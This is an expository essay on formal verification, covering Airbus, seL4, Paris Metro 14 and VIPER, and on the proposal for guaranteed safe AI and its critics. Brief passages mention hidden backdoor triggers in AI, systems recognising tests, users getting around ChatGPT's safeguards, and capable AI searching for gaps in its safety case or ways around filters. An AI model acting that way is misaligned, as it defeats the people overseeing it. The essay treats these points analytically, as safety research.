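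Developers must still run the program on the real computer. A proof usually concerns the source code, but the aircraft runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. The developers therefore have to show that the proved properties still hold in the machine code. Military Embedded Systems describes one way to do this for the programming language SPARK, which is to turn the contracts into checks that run during the integration tests. If the compiler has broken a proved property, one of these checks will very probably fail.

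### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus has used proofs in place of some tests since 2002, well before the standard explicitly allowed it. A unit test runs one small part of a program, such as a single function, on chosen inputs. In unit proof, as Airbus calls it, an engineer writes the function's low-level requirements in logic, a programmer writes the function in C, and a tool tries to prove that the code meets the requirements. Airbus first used the method on a critical application for the A380, and later on the A400M and the A350.

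*Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, gives a real example, a function that reads a hardware register to find out whether a data transfer is still running, has failed or has finished. The contract requires the function to read the register exactly once and to return the right one of three answers for every combination of the relevant bits. The tool proved without human help that the function meets this contract. The proof takes the meaning of the bits from the chip's data sheet, so if the chip sets the wrong bit, the function will return the wrong answer while still meeting its contract.

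Unit proof also misses some mistakes between functions. The tool replaces each called function with a simplified stand-in, so it does not detect whether the programmer has misunderstood what that function does. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, describes research on proving groups of functions together to catch such errors. Airbus wrote its high-level requirements in ordinary language and continued to verify them by testing the integrated software.

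The certification authorities accepted unit proof as an alternative way of complying with the old standard. Airbus had to use both proofs and human reviews to convince them that the proved properties covered everything the code could do. It also had to qualify the proof tool by running it on representative cases and checking the results, so confidence in the proofs rests partly on tests of the tool.

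Souyris and colleagues expect that DO-178 will always require tests on real hardware. Another reason they give for keeping many of these tests is that a new aircraft often has new computers as well as new software, and running the software helps expose faults in the computers. A company that removed all the tests its proofs had made unnecessary would lose this benefit.

Airbus's experience shows that a proof can replace a unit test, but not that it makes aircraft safer. Airbus adopted proof mainly to reduce the cost of verification. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that nobody had attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements since the introduction of the 1992 standard, which relied mostly on tests. They also observed that errors found in service tend to be in the requirements, which a proof of the code does not check.

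### Paris Metro line 14

The Paris transport operator RATP opened line 14 with driverless trains in October 1998. Engineers developed its safety-critical software with the B method. They first wrote an abstract model of what the software must do, then added detail in stages, proving at each stage that the more detailed model still satisfied the previous one. The final model was close enough to a program for a translator to turn it into code.

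For line 14, the engineers wrote about 110,000 lines in the B language and generated about 86,000 lines of Ada code. They had to prove about 28,000 statements. They dropped unit tests for the proved software but still tested the complete system, including trains on the track.

The proofs show that the code does what the abstract model requires, but not that the model contains every rule needed for safety or, as with the stopping-distance theorem, that a train brakes as hard as the designers assumed. The engineers also had to protect against processor faults, so they encoded the data to let the system detect errors. Proof was one part of the evidence for opening the line. The method spread to other metros, and Alstom and Siemens adopted it for their train-control software.

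### The seL4 kernel

Proofs can also cover software that has to work with programs nobody has verified. The kernel of an operating system controls which programs can use the memory and the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the computer. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that the C code of a small kernel, seL4, does what its specification requires for every possible input. If the premises hold, certain common faults, such as writing beyond the end of a block of memory, cannot occur in the verified code. In the original proof, they assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some 600 lines of assembly code were correct.

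Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, one of the kernel's developers, what they still tested. Klein listed five things:

- code that the proof assumes to be correct;
- versions of the kernel that the proof does not cover;
- whether the verified functions do what their users expect;
- speed and other properties that involve time;
- whether the kernel works with other software.

Tests of what users expect check the specification itself, and the other tests mostly concern premises or properties that the proof does not cover. None of them has to try every input to the verified code, which would be impossible. A kernel is also only one component, so a regulator assessing a medical device or vehicle that uses seL4 would need evidence about the rest of the system.

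### What a proof costs

The developers of seL4 wrote about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. The proof took about 20 person-years, or roughly half a working day per line of C, including time spent on reusable tools and methods. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years.

Proving narrower properties takes much less work. Moy and Ledinot report that Dassault-Aviation used formal tools on flight-control software for its Falcon jets, which comes in units of about 50,000 lines. At seL4's rate, a full proof of one unit would take about 115 person-years. Dassault instead proved a few hundred statements, mostly that certain values stay within range, and checked for errors such as numerical overflow. An expert needed about a month to set up the analysis. It saved no work for a single release, but it saved roughly a person-month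 on every new release after that because engineers no longer had to repeat the checks by hand.

At Airbus, Brahmi and colleagues found that unit proof could verify about 90% of the code in a new development process, and that about 90% of the proofs were automatic once an engineer had supplied the loop invariants. They expected to improve productivity in design and unit verification by 50% but had not yet measured the gain. They could not yet meet the original target, a 75% cut in the cost of these activities, partly because automatic proof does not reduce the time people spend deciding what the functions should do.

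By 2026, AI models could write long proofs in Lean and similar languages, whose proof checkers verify every step. This suits formal verification well, because nobody has to trust whoever wrote a proof that a reliable checker has accepted. AI models can also suggest loop invariants, and a bad suggestion does little harm. For the division program, a model might propose that r is always greater than zero, which the tool would reject because r starts at zero when a is zero.

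A bad contract is more dangerous. Suppose an AI model writes the division program and its contract, but leaves out the condition that r must be less than b. The postcondition is then only that a = q·b + r. A program that sets q to 0 and r to a, and then stops, satisfies it without dividing anything, and the checker will accept the proof. Somebody has to read the contract and notice that it is too weak. Airbus's engineers already review their contracts by hand to check that each one determines every output, and this review is still necessary when proofs are easier to produce.

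## The proposal to guarantee the safety of advanced AI by proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers equip AI systems with a mathematical guarantee about their effects on the world. Airbus's engineers can prove that a function reads a register correctly because a data sheet describes what the register does. Nobody has a data sheet for the people, markets and living things that an advanced AI system would affect, so the seventeen researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, propose to write something like one.

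### The three components

A guaranteed safe AI system has three parts besides the AI itself. The safety specification states which effects on the world are acceptable. The world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world. The verifier shows that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can check.

The stopping-distance theorem has the same parts on a small scale. The specification is that the vehicle stops within a certain distance, the world model is the set of assumptions about reaction time and braking, and the certificate is a few lines of algebra.

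Dalrymple and colleagues add that the specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. They also require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. The premise that a vehicle brakes at a rate of "at least b" is cautious in this sense because it also allows for every higher braking rate.

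A world model can express some uncertainty as probabilities. Where nobody can justify a probability, the model can instead list what might happen, and the verifier has to account for every possibility. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way. The model would allow for a pedestrian either stepping into the road or staying out of it, and the verifier would have to show that the car avoids her in both cases. But if the model includes too many possible human actions, it rules out almost every useful action by the system. For example, a car could hardly drive past a bus stop if it had to avoid anyone who might leap in front of it.

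The AI can remain a black box because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. It may likewise be easier to write a readable model of the world than to make a capable AI readable, though they call this an empirical question.

The proposal also includes monitors that check the world model against what happens while the system runs. If the two don't match, a backup system takes over. In a driverless car, the backup has to bring the car safely to a stop, because simply switching off the controller at speed would cause an accident.

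### What counts as a guarantee

The strongest guarantee is a formal proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs. The definition also allows a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that approaches the exact value the longer the computer runs.

A probability limit can have a very short certificate. Suppose wind pushes a drone sideways. In the world model, its drift grows by a metre each second with probability 1/3 and shrinks by a metre with probability 2/3, until the drone is back on course. It hits a wall if the drift reaches 20 metres. Give each drift of n metres the score

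V(n) = 2^(n − 20).

The score is 1 at the wall. One more metre of drift doubles it and one metre less halves it, so the average score a second later is

(1/3)·2V + (2/3)·V/2 = V.

The average score therefore never rises. A drone that starts one metre off course has a score of 2⁻¹⁹. If it hits the wall with probability p, its average final score is at least p, and this cannot exceed its starting score. So p is at most 2⁻¹⁹, or about two in a million.

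Finding a suitable score can be hard, but checking it takes only 19 small sums, one for each drift from 1 to 19 metres. Because the check doesn't depend on who found the score or how, an untrusted AI could propose it and a simple program could check it.

However, the certificate depends on the wind. If stronger gusts make the drift as likely to grow as to shrink, the true probability of hitting the wall is 1 in 20, which is more than 20,000 times the guaranteed figure, even though the calculation is still correct for the original wind.

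An estimate that only becomes exact in the long run is weaker. In the original wind, the true probability is about one in a million. Someone who simulated 100,000 flights would probably see no collision at all and estimate the probability as zero. With enough simulations the estimate would approach the right value, but an assessor has to stop at some point and may not know how far off the estimate still is. (Some researchers hope for comparable long-run results about what AI models learn in training.)

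Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. A verifier that only guarantees convergence in the long run is at level 6, but they say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, where the assessor also knows how much a finite run has left uncovered. Their definition of guaranteed safe AI is therefore looser than their standard for a strong guarantee. A claim that a system is "guaranteed safe" means little until its developers say which kind of guarantee they have.

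### Why they consider testing insufficient

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests find real faults, but testers can miss a serious one. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also build in a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find. People will attack AI systems too, and they may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

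They also worry that tests may not represent real use, because a system may recognise them or the world may change afterwards. They write that if a driverless car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. By Littlewood and Strigini's method, the probability of this is 1 − 1/e, or 63%, so "probably" is correct but weak. The figure no longer applies if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars.

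More aggressive drivers would also invalidate a world model, but its assumptions about other drivers are written down, so a monitor can check for the change. The same assumptions are easy to overlook when the evidence is a record of accident-free miles.

Dalrymple and colleagues support their case with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas fewer than 0.4% now fail per decade. They credit this improvement to a deeper theory of civil engineering. The history is good evidence that theory helps, but weaker evidence for proof, because bridge engineers use theory to estimate loads and then add a safety margin, and they learned which loads to worry about partly from the collapses. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves recommend a mix of methods that includes testing.

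### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claim

Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who both signed the 2024 proposal, had gone further a year earlier in *Provably Safe Systems*. They called proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They argued that even a superhuman intelligence, which may find a weakness that every tester missed, cannot do what is mathematically impossible.

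It can still look for a false premise. As Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In some memory chips, for example, a program can flip bits it has no permission to change by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending the proofs to the hardware. They want to build simple sensors, memory and processors that come with proofs based on physics, then combine them into larger systems whose proofs rely on those of the parts. The hardware would have to reveal any tampering, and some devices would erase their secret keys if opened. For the AI itself, they suggest extracting the methods a neural network has learned and rewriting them as ordinary software, which is easier to verify.

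Whether proof is the "only path" depends on what counts as a guarantee. If only a proof counts, the claim is true almost by definition. If a guarantee means enough confidence to put a system into use, airliners are a counterexample, since people fly in them without a proof that covers the whole aircraft. Tegmark and Omohundro can reply that an AI might look for gaps in its own safety case, while an airliner does not. That is a good reason to demand more of such an AI, but it does not show that proof can provide the missing assurance. The joint paper of 2024 is more cautious and says that guaranteed safe AI may not be the only route to quantitative guarantees.

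### A DNA synthesiser, part by part

Dalrymple and colleagues propose, among other applications, a safeguard for machines that make DNA to order. A modest version would be a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. An ambitious version would examine any sequence and verify that the risk of harmful uses stays below a cautious limit.

For the modest machine, biologists and health authorities could write the specification, which would contain a list of forbidden sequences and a rule for how similar an order may be to one of them. Other biologists would review the list, but no proof can show that it is complete. Engineers would write the world model, which mainly has to describe how the machine joins the building blocks of DNA in the order its software requests. They can check the model by making harmless sequences and reading them back. Programmers would then prove that the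 software never requests a forbidden sequence, and a proof checker would confirm the proof. This work is demanding but resembles what Airbus and the seL4 team have done. The guarantee also depends on preventing anyone from replacing the software or opening the machine.

The ambitious system needs a world model that relates a molecule's structure to disease. Nobody can write this by hand for every possible sequence, so developers would have to train an AI to produce much of it. Dalrymple and colleagues would prefer a model that human experts have fully audited. The experts could compare its predictions with what biologists know about existing organisms. But the sequences that matter most are unfamiliar, and nobody should make a possible new pathogen and expose people to it to check the model's predictions. Testing the world model therefore runs into the same obstacle that made a proof attractive.

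The specification also becomes harder to write. Someone has to decide what level of risk is acceptable, and a sequence that helps develop a vaccine may also help someone cause harm. Even if the verifier makes no mistakes, a certificate that the risk is below one in a million would be no more reliable than the biology in the model.

The system could refuse every sequence that the model cannot assess with confidence. As with the 727-metre gap between cars, a wider margin for ignorance makes the machine less useful. The restriction might be acceptable for routine orders, but it could rule out most research on new organisms.

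### How far proof reaches for neural networks

To verify the AI itself and not only its outputs, developers have to prove something about a neural network. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues had an early success in 2017, when they verified properties of ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Engineers had replaced a large table of advice with 45 small networks. Each had 300 hidden units, took in five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scored five possible pieces of advice.

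The researchers proved, for example, that one of the networks always advises a strong right turn if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left. They also found an input for which a network violated a property it was supposed to have. The proofs assume that the five numbers are correct, so they do not cover a faulty sensor.

Proofs like these are difficult because units can treat positive and negative inputs differently. A common type of unit outputs max(0, z), so it passes on a positive input and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose a network takes a number x between −1 and 1, feeds it to two units that calculate max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and adds the results. The sum is the absolute value of x, so it is never more than 1. A tool that tracks only ranges calculates that each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and so gives 2 as the limit for the sum. To find the true limit,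 it has to handle positive and negative x separately, because only one unit's output is above zero in each case.

Each further unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical tools therefore try to split into cases only where the ranges are too loose. These tools have improved greatly. By 2022, an annual competition for them included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but the property to be checked was only that small changes to the pixels of a given picture should not change its label. A proof of this kind covers one picture and its near neighbours, provided that rounding errors in the tool do not invalidate it.

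Large language models are hard to verify because they can have hundreds of billions of parameters, and also because safety requirements are hard to state formally. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, so nobody can express the requirement as a rule about the network's inputs and outputs alone. The requirement could instead be that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of the network. A simpler substitute, such as a list of banned topics, may match people's judgement in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system searches for ways around it.

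For networks that control physical equipment, certificates like the drone's score are more promising. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann, director of a British research programme on the subject, doubted that anyone could find a direct proof that a network running a power grid keeps it stable. A second neural network might learn a certificate, which a small trusted program would check. The check is harder than for the drone because a grid has infinitely many states, so the program has to cover whole regions of them at once. The result would again depend on a model of the grid.

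### Objections to the world model

Critics of the proposal point out that no engineered system in physical use comes with a proof of how it will behave in the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop its computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. The objection is a practical counterpart to the philosopher James Fetzer's argument that a proof applies only to a mathematical model.

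Defenders reply that engineers rarely tried to build such systems because proofs took a lot of work and the need was less urgent. They say AI is greatly reducing that work, and that designers can choose systems that are easy to verify instead of trying to prove things about existing ones. This answers the objection for software and perhaps for simple machines. It is less convincing for biology or human behaviour, which nobody designed. The main obstacle there has been a lack of accurate models, which a better theorem prover does not produce.

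The critics' main example is DNA. They argue that predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, scientists simulated about 20 minutes in the life of a bacterial cell that biologists had stripped down to almost the minimum it needs to live. A human body has around 36 trillion cells, which are more complicated. A simulation would also have to start from measurements of the body. When researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the data filled 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes).

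This is a strong argument against the ambitious screening system, but it does not apply to the modest one, which only compares orders with a list of known pathogens. Defenders have complained that critics attack the most extreme version of the idea. The complaint is partly fair, but Dalrymple and colleagues proposed both versions, and a list of known pathogens offers little protection against an AI that can design new ones.

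Some defenders add that physicists already have a complete theory of the forces at work in everyday life, so models of cells and machines could in principle be based on it. But to predict how water or steel will behave, engineers use separate approximations for each purpose and correct them by measurement, rather than deriving the behaviour from particle physics. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even perfect physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that have to be observed.

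They reply to the general objection that the world is too complex in several ways. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that meets its specification in the model for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose a system takes one step per second and ε is one in a million. The guarantee is then about 92% for a day, but practically zero for a year of 31.5 million steps. To guarantee 99% for a year, ε must be about 3 in ten billion. By the 3/n rule, establishing this from a clean record alone would take 300 years on one system. The formula is useful because it tells developers how good the model has to be, but they still need evidence that the model is that good, and collecting it through clean trials is as slow as before.

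Another reply is that an AI can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate models of the world must be possible. This is plausible, but an attacker needs to predict the consequences of only one plan, whereas a verifier has to cover every plan the AI might choose. The AI's own model may also consist of numbers that no human can audit.

Their last reply, probably the best of the three, is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This justifies building world models, but not the confidence that the word "guaranteed" suggests, because an explicit assumption can still be false.

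The critics also ask how a buyer would know that a proof applies to the machine in front of them. The wiring might differ from the design, or the manufacturer might have added a back door. The user of an online chatbot cannot see the system at all. Dalrymple and colleagues had said that certificates would help with international agreements because outsiders could check them with little need for trust. By 2026, Ammann listed showing that a proof concerns the system in question among the problems her programme still had to solve.

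### What became of the programme

The main attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. It aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through gatekeepers. Nine teams began work on applications, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

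In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to train specialised AI for the gatekeeper, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple said in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have most of the required abilities anyway. ARIA put the money into tools for writing and checking proofs.

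The agency later dropped the planned second phase of applications to physical systems but let the existing projects finish. It explained on its programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, that rapid progress in AI had refuted the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann added in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser.

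The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and on protecting code in Android phones. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA invites further teams to build software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs. These teams must state what they assume about attackers, and a separate team tests each verified system by attacking it.

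HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, is a precedent for this. Expert attackers failed to defeat its formally verified components, including the seL4 kernel, on real systems such as a manned helicopter. Software is a favourable case for proof because much of its environment is also software, which engineers can describe exactly. Even for software, ARIA pays people to attack the premises of the proofs.

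ARIA said it changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers. No failed attempt to guarantee the safety of a physical system prompted the change. But the programme is now trying less directly to produce the example that critics asked for, a strong guarantee about an AI system acting in the physical world. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. The programme ends in late 2027, and in May 2026 she had not decided whether to open another call for applications before then.

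## The view that a proof reaches only a mathematical model

The objection that nobody can prove how a physical machine will behave is older than the proposal for guaranteed safe AI. The philosopher James Fetzer raised it against ordinary computer programs in 1988 in "Program Verification: The Very Idea", and the article caused an uproar among computer scientists. The logician Jon Barwise recalls in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* that some readers accused the journal's editor of irresponsibility for publishing it, while one thought Fetzer had not gone nearly far enough.

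### Fetzer's argument

Fetzer's main target was Tony Hoare. In 1969, Hoare had written that all the consequences of running a program could in principle be worked out from its text "by means of purely deductive reasoning". Fetzer's argument against this runs roughly as follows:

1. A proof establishes relations between abstract objects, such as an algorithm and a specification.
2. A program running on a computer is a physical process.
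3. People can only learn how a physical process behaves from experience, which never gives certainty.
4. A guarantee requires certainty.
5. Therefore, no proof can guarantee what a computer will do when it runs a program.

Suppose a computer uses the division program from earlier to divide 12 by 4, and a stray particle flips a bit in the memory cell that holds the answer. The computer may then return 7 instead of 3. The proof that the program divides correctly contains no mistake, but it applies to an idealised computer whose memory never changes by itself.

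Fetzer believed that the fourth premise came from his opponents. William Bevier and two other verification researchers summarised his argument in a letter, starting from the premise that verification is supposed to guarantee a program's performance by mathematical means. According to Barwise, Fetzer accepted the summary as long as this premise described what supporters of verification thought.

Readers drew two conclusions from the argument. The weak conclusion is that a proof tells us only that a machine's output will be correct if the machine works as the system model describes. The strong conclusion is that nobody can verify a real program, and that trying is mostly wasted effort. Fetzer denied that verification could, even in theory, become a general and completely reliable way to guarantee how programs perform. The weak conclusion is enough to support this denial, because he was denying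 only that verification could be completely reliable.

The strong conclusion also depends on the assumption that a proof is worth little unless it gives certainty. John Dobson and Brian Randell, whom the journal invited to put the dispute into perspective, rejected this assumption. They distinguished the reasons something is true from the reasons for believing it. A computer gives the right answer because of its circuits, but a proof can still be a good reason to expect the answer to be right.

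### Proofs that nobody reads

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had attacked program verification in 1979 for a different reason. They pointed out that mathematicians rarely write out a proof in full formal detail. They come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to others and use the result, so somebody is likely to notice a mistake. Proofs about programs are long and dull, and each concerns a single program, so hardly anyone wants to read them.

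This is a doubt about whether the theorem is true, whereas Fetzer's argument would apply even if every proof were perfect. Fetzer thought De Millo and his colleagues had confused proofs with sketches of proofs. On his account, journals mostly print sketches, and readers are supposed to judge whether someone could expand a sketch into a formal proof.

The usual reply to De Millo and colleagues is that a computer can check the proof. No community of mathematicians would read the 200,000 lines of the seL4 proof, but a proof checker can go through them every time someone changes the kernel. In *Fetzer*, a message to the System Safety Mailing List, Ladkin (2019) agrees that formal proofs of programs are impenetrable but does not think this is much to worry about.

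People still have to read the specification, and Barwise worried that formal notation makes this harder. He noted that people often make mistakes when translating an English description into logic, and he recommended first describing an algorithm in the language mathematicians ordinarily use.

De Millo and colleagues also predicted that an automatic verifier would never accept a real program of 20,000 lines, because anything so large and complex contains faults. The proved software for Paris Metro line 14 is more than four times as long. But its engineers designed it for proof from the start, whereas De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who submits a finished program and then tries to repair it. Their prediction may still hold for most existing software.

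### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The people who assessed the threat did not believe the report, because the system was new, international tension was fairly low, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The station had in fact detected its own radar signals reflected from the rising moon.

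In *The Limits of Correctness*, the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) asked whether a proof that the program was correct would have prevented the false alarm, and saw no reason to think so. The designers had not thought of the moon, so they would probably have left it out of a formal specification too. The program could then have met that specification and still raised the false alarm.

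Designers have to simplify the world before they can write a program for it. For example, the designers of a traffic light assume that vehicles take a certain time to cross a junction. Smith once saw a tractor that was only halfway across when the other road got a green light. A proof would not have exposed the problem, because it shows that a program meets its specification, and the designers would have based both on the same assumption. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to stop calling such proofs "correctness" proofs, which he considered "somewhere between misleading and immoral". He suggested "relative consistency" instead.

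A specification can also be too weak, like the division program's contract without the condition that r is less than b. Smith's example is a program that has to split a number into two factors. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification.

Running the factoring program exposes its fault at once. A simulated missile attack would probably not have exposed the fault at Thule, because the designers would have built the simulation on the same model of the sky. As Smith puts it, simulations test how a program relates to a model, but not how the model relates to the world.

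Smith concluded that a proof can supplement experience in real use but not replace it. At Thule, real use revealed the fault, and people were there to stop it from causing a disaster. But Smith was writing for a conference on accidental nuclear war, and he worried about, among other systems, the missile shield the United States was then planning. It would need an estimated ten million lines of code, and nobody could test it in a real attack. Smith did not claim to know another way to make such a system trustworthy, but he suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow weapons systems down.

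Smith's criticism is more useful to an engineer than Fetzer's. The gap Fetzer described exists for every computer, yet computers mostly do what their designers expect. Smith argued that some systems fail badly because their designers left something relevant about the surroundings out of the model.

One possible response is to include the program's surroundings in the theorem. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), John McCarthy, a pioneer of both AI and program verification, imagined a program that clears aircraft to land. He distinguished two kinds of specification for it, using terms from the philosophy of language. An "illocutionary" specification concerns only the program's inputs, outputs and data. It might require the program to clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has reported leaving the runway. Whether the program does this is a purely mathematical question.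 A "perlocutionary" specification concerns the program's effect on the world, in this case that the aircraft land safely.

McCarthy thought someone could prove the second kind too, but only within a mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft. The theory would have to assume that the sensors locate the aircraft correctly, the radios work, the pilots obey, and every nearby aircraft uses the system. The designers at Thule could have drawn up a similar list, but it would have prevented the false alarm only if one of them had thought to include the moon.

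### The VIPER microprocessor

In the 1980s, researchers at Britain's Ministry of Defence designed a microprocessor for uses in which a fault could kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power. They called it VIPER, for Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability, and kept it simple to make it easier to verify. They described it at several levels of detail, each meant to implement the level above. The ministry hired a group at the University of Cambridge to do part of the verification, and Avra Cohn did the proofs.

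In 1989, Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, explained how far the work had got:

- The top level describes what each instruction does to the memory and the visible registers. Cohn proved that the second level, which splits each instruction into a series of events, has the same effects. But both levels represent the arithmetic unit by the same expression, so this proof did not show that VIPER adds correctly.
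- The third level, called the block model, includes the arithmetic. Cohn derived the effect of every instruction in this model, which took several million elementary inferences, but had not completed the comparison with the top level.
- One of the designers had checked the design of the circuit's logic gates by a special simulation method. As far as Cohn knew, nobody had formally proved anything at or near this level.

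The top level also left out what happens when an operator resets the processor, so even a complete proof would not have shown that VIPER resets properly.

The advertising was much less careful. Promotional material offered VIPER with "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it", and another company wrote that the gate-level design "has been proven to conform" to the specification. Cohn thought the first claim might be merely imprecise, since nobody can prove anything about a physical chip. She considered the second arguably false, and warned that people who relied on such claims in dangerous applications could cause a catastrophe.

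The verification found minor mistakes in the top two descriptions, but the chips did not appear to have them. Cohn suspected that the manufacturers had worked from different documents. If so, the chips could also have had faults that were absent from the descriptions she studied. Cohn herself swapped the names of two lines when she translated the block diagram into logic. The results she derived from the faulty version looked plausible, and she found the mistake later through an unsystematic inspection.

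Cohn guessed that proofs about such abstract designs still contributed fairly little to the reliability of real systems. She saw this as a reason to do more research, with more detailed models and closer links between designers, verifiers and manufacturers.

The difference between the proof and the advertising also mattered commercially. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie describes a businessman who had put much of his limited capital into VIPER technology licensed from the ministry. The company, Charter Technologies, sued the ministry over what it had been told about the proof. It went into liquidation before the case came to court, so no judge ruled on what a seller may call a proof. Cohn cites two documents for the claim that the chip had been proved to conform, and one of them is Charter's own brochure.

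The lack of a gate-level proof does not support Fetzer, because more work could have supplied one. The claim about the chip does illustrate his weak conclusion, because even a finished proof would have left open whether the factory had made each chip according to the design and whether the chip would keep working.

### Were the claims always conditional?

Many verification researchers replied that Fetzer had refuted a claim nobody made. In *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position*, posted to the early discussion network Usenet from an account called Philosophy Dept (1990), Fetzer insisted that he had attacked Hoare's position and not the whole field. Charlie Martin answered that Fetzer's point was as well known as the fact that ice melts. He quoted a 1982 textbook, according to which a proof concerns an abstract machine and whether it holds in practice depends on the hardware.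 He also quoted the verification researcher Donald Good, who wrote in 1985 that the mathematical approach "offers no absolutes".

Hoare was also more careful than his critics suggested. After Barwise quoted the famous sentence from 1969, the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to point out that the quotation omitted the phrase "in any given environment", which qualified Hoare's claim about the consequences of executing a program. Barwise replied that the phrase is ambiguous. If the environment is a mathematical model of the computer, deduction can establish the consequences, but if it is the real computer, Fetzer's objection applies. Dudley added that when Hoare later called computers "mathematical machines", he also said that all the actual evidence was against these principles.

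But some people did make the strong claims. *Mathematical checking of programs (quoting Tony Hoare)* (henry, 1986), a post to an online forum on computer risks, quotes Hoare as calling proof "technically, a completely reliable method" of ensuring that programs are correct, although Hoare qualified this in the same sentence. Martin conceded that Hoare had also written that a proven program no longer needs tests, a view Martin considered folly. McCarthy said the goal of verification was to eliminate the need to test a program on individual cases. The VIPER advertisements offered customers a proof about a chip without mentioning any conditions.

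The researchers' reply is therefore right about the careful literature but not about everything said on behalf of verification. Loose wording makes the confusion worse. The blogger egdaylight complains that computer scientists still often say "program" when they mean another representation of it. Barwise called this kind of mistake the "Fallacy of Identification", the failure to distinguish a mathematical model from the thing it represents. He thought mathematicians could safely treat the two as the same while looking for a proof, but had to separate them again once they had found it.

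### Would the argument condemn all applied mathematics?

Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, replies that physicists also prove theorems about models. Newton's laws describe an idealised world and fail for electrons and black holes, but they are accurate enough to land people on the moon. If the gap between a model and the world made proofs about programs worthless, it would make physics worthless too.

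This is a convincing reply to the strong conclusion, and Fetzer did not really dispute it. In the Usenet argument, he wrote that he had always accepted that verification could exist as a branch of applied mathematics. Barwise held a similar view, and also argued that models of computers are better than most because people design computers and understand how they work. Bevier and his colleagues made a similar claim about individual logic gates, whose physical behaviour differs so little from the mathematical description that they considered the difference unimportant.

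The comparison with physics has limits, though. If an engineer's figure for the earth's gravity is slightly wrong, the predicted orbit of a satellite will usually be only slightly wrong. Barwise noted that nearly true axioms lead to nearly true conclusions if the world is "continuous enough". Software often lacks this continuity, as the flipped bit in the division program shows. Hardware designers compensate by making each gate treat a range of voltages as a 1, which removes small disturbances but not large ones.

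Physicists also trust Newton's laws within their limits because they have checked so many predictions. A common processor has a similar record. Millions of copies run all kinds of programs every day, which supports the premise that the processor carries out its instructions correctly, even for a program that nobody has run before. The designers at Thule had no such record for their assumptions about what the radar would detect. Barwise thought that modelling the computer itself, or the solar system, was "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a computer's users and surroundings.

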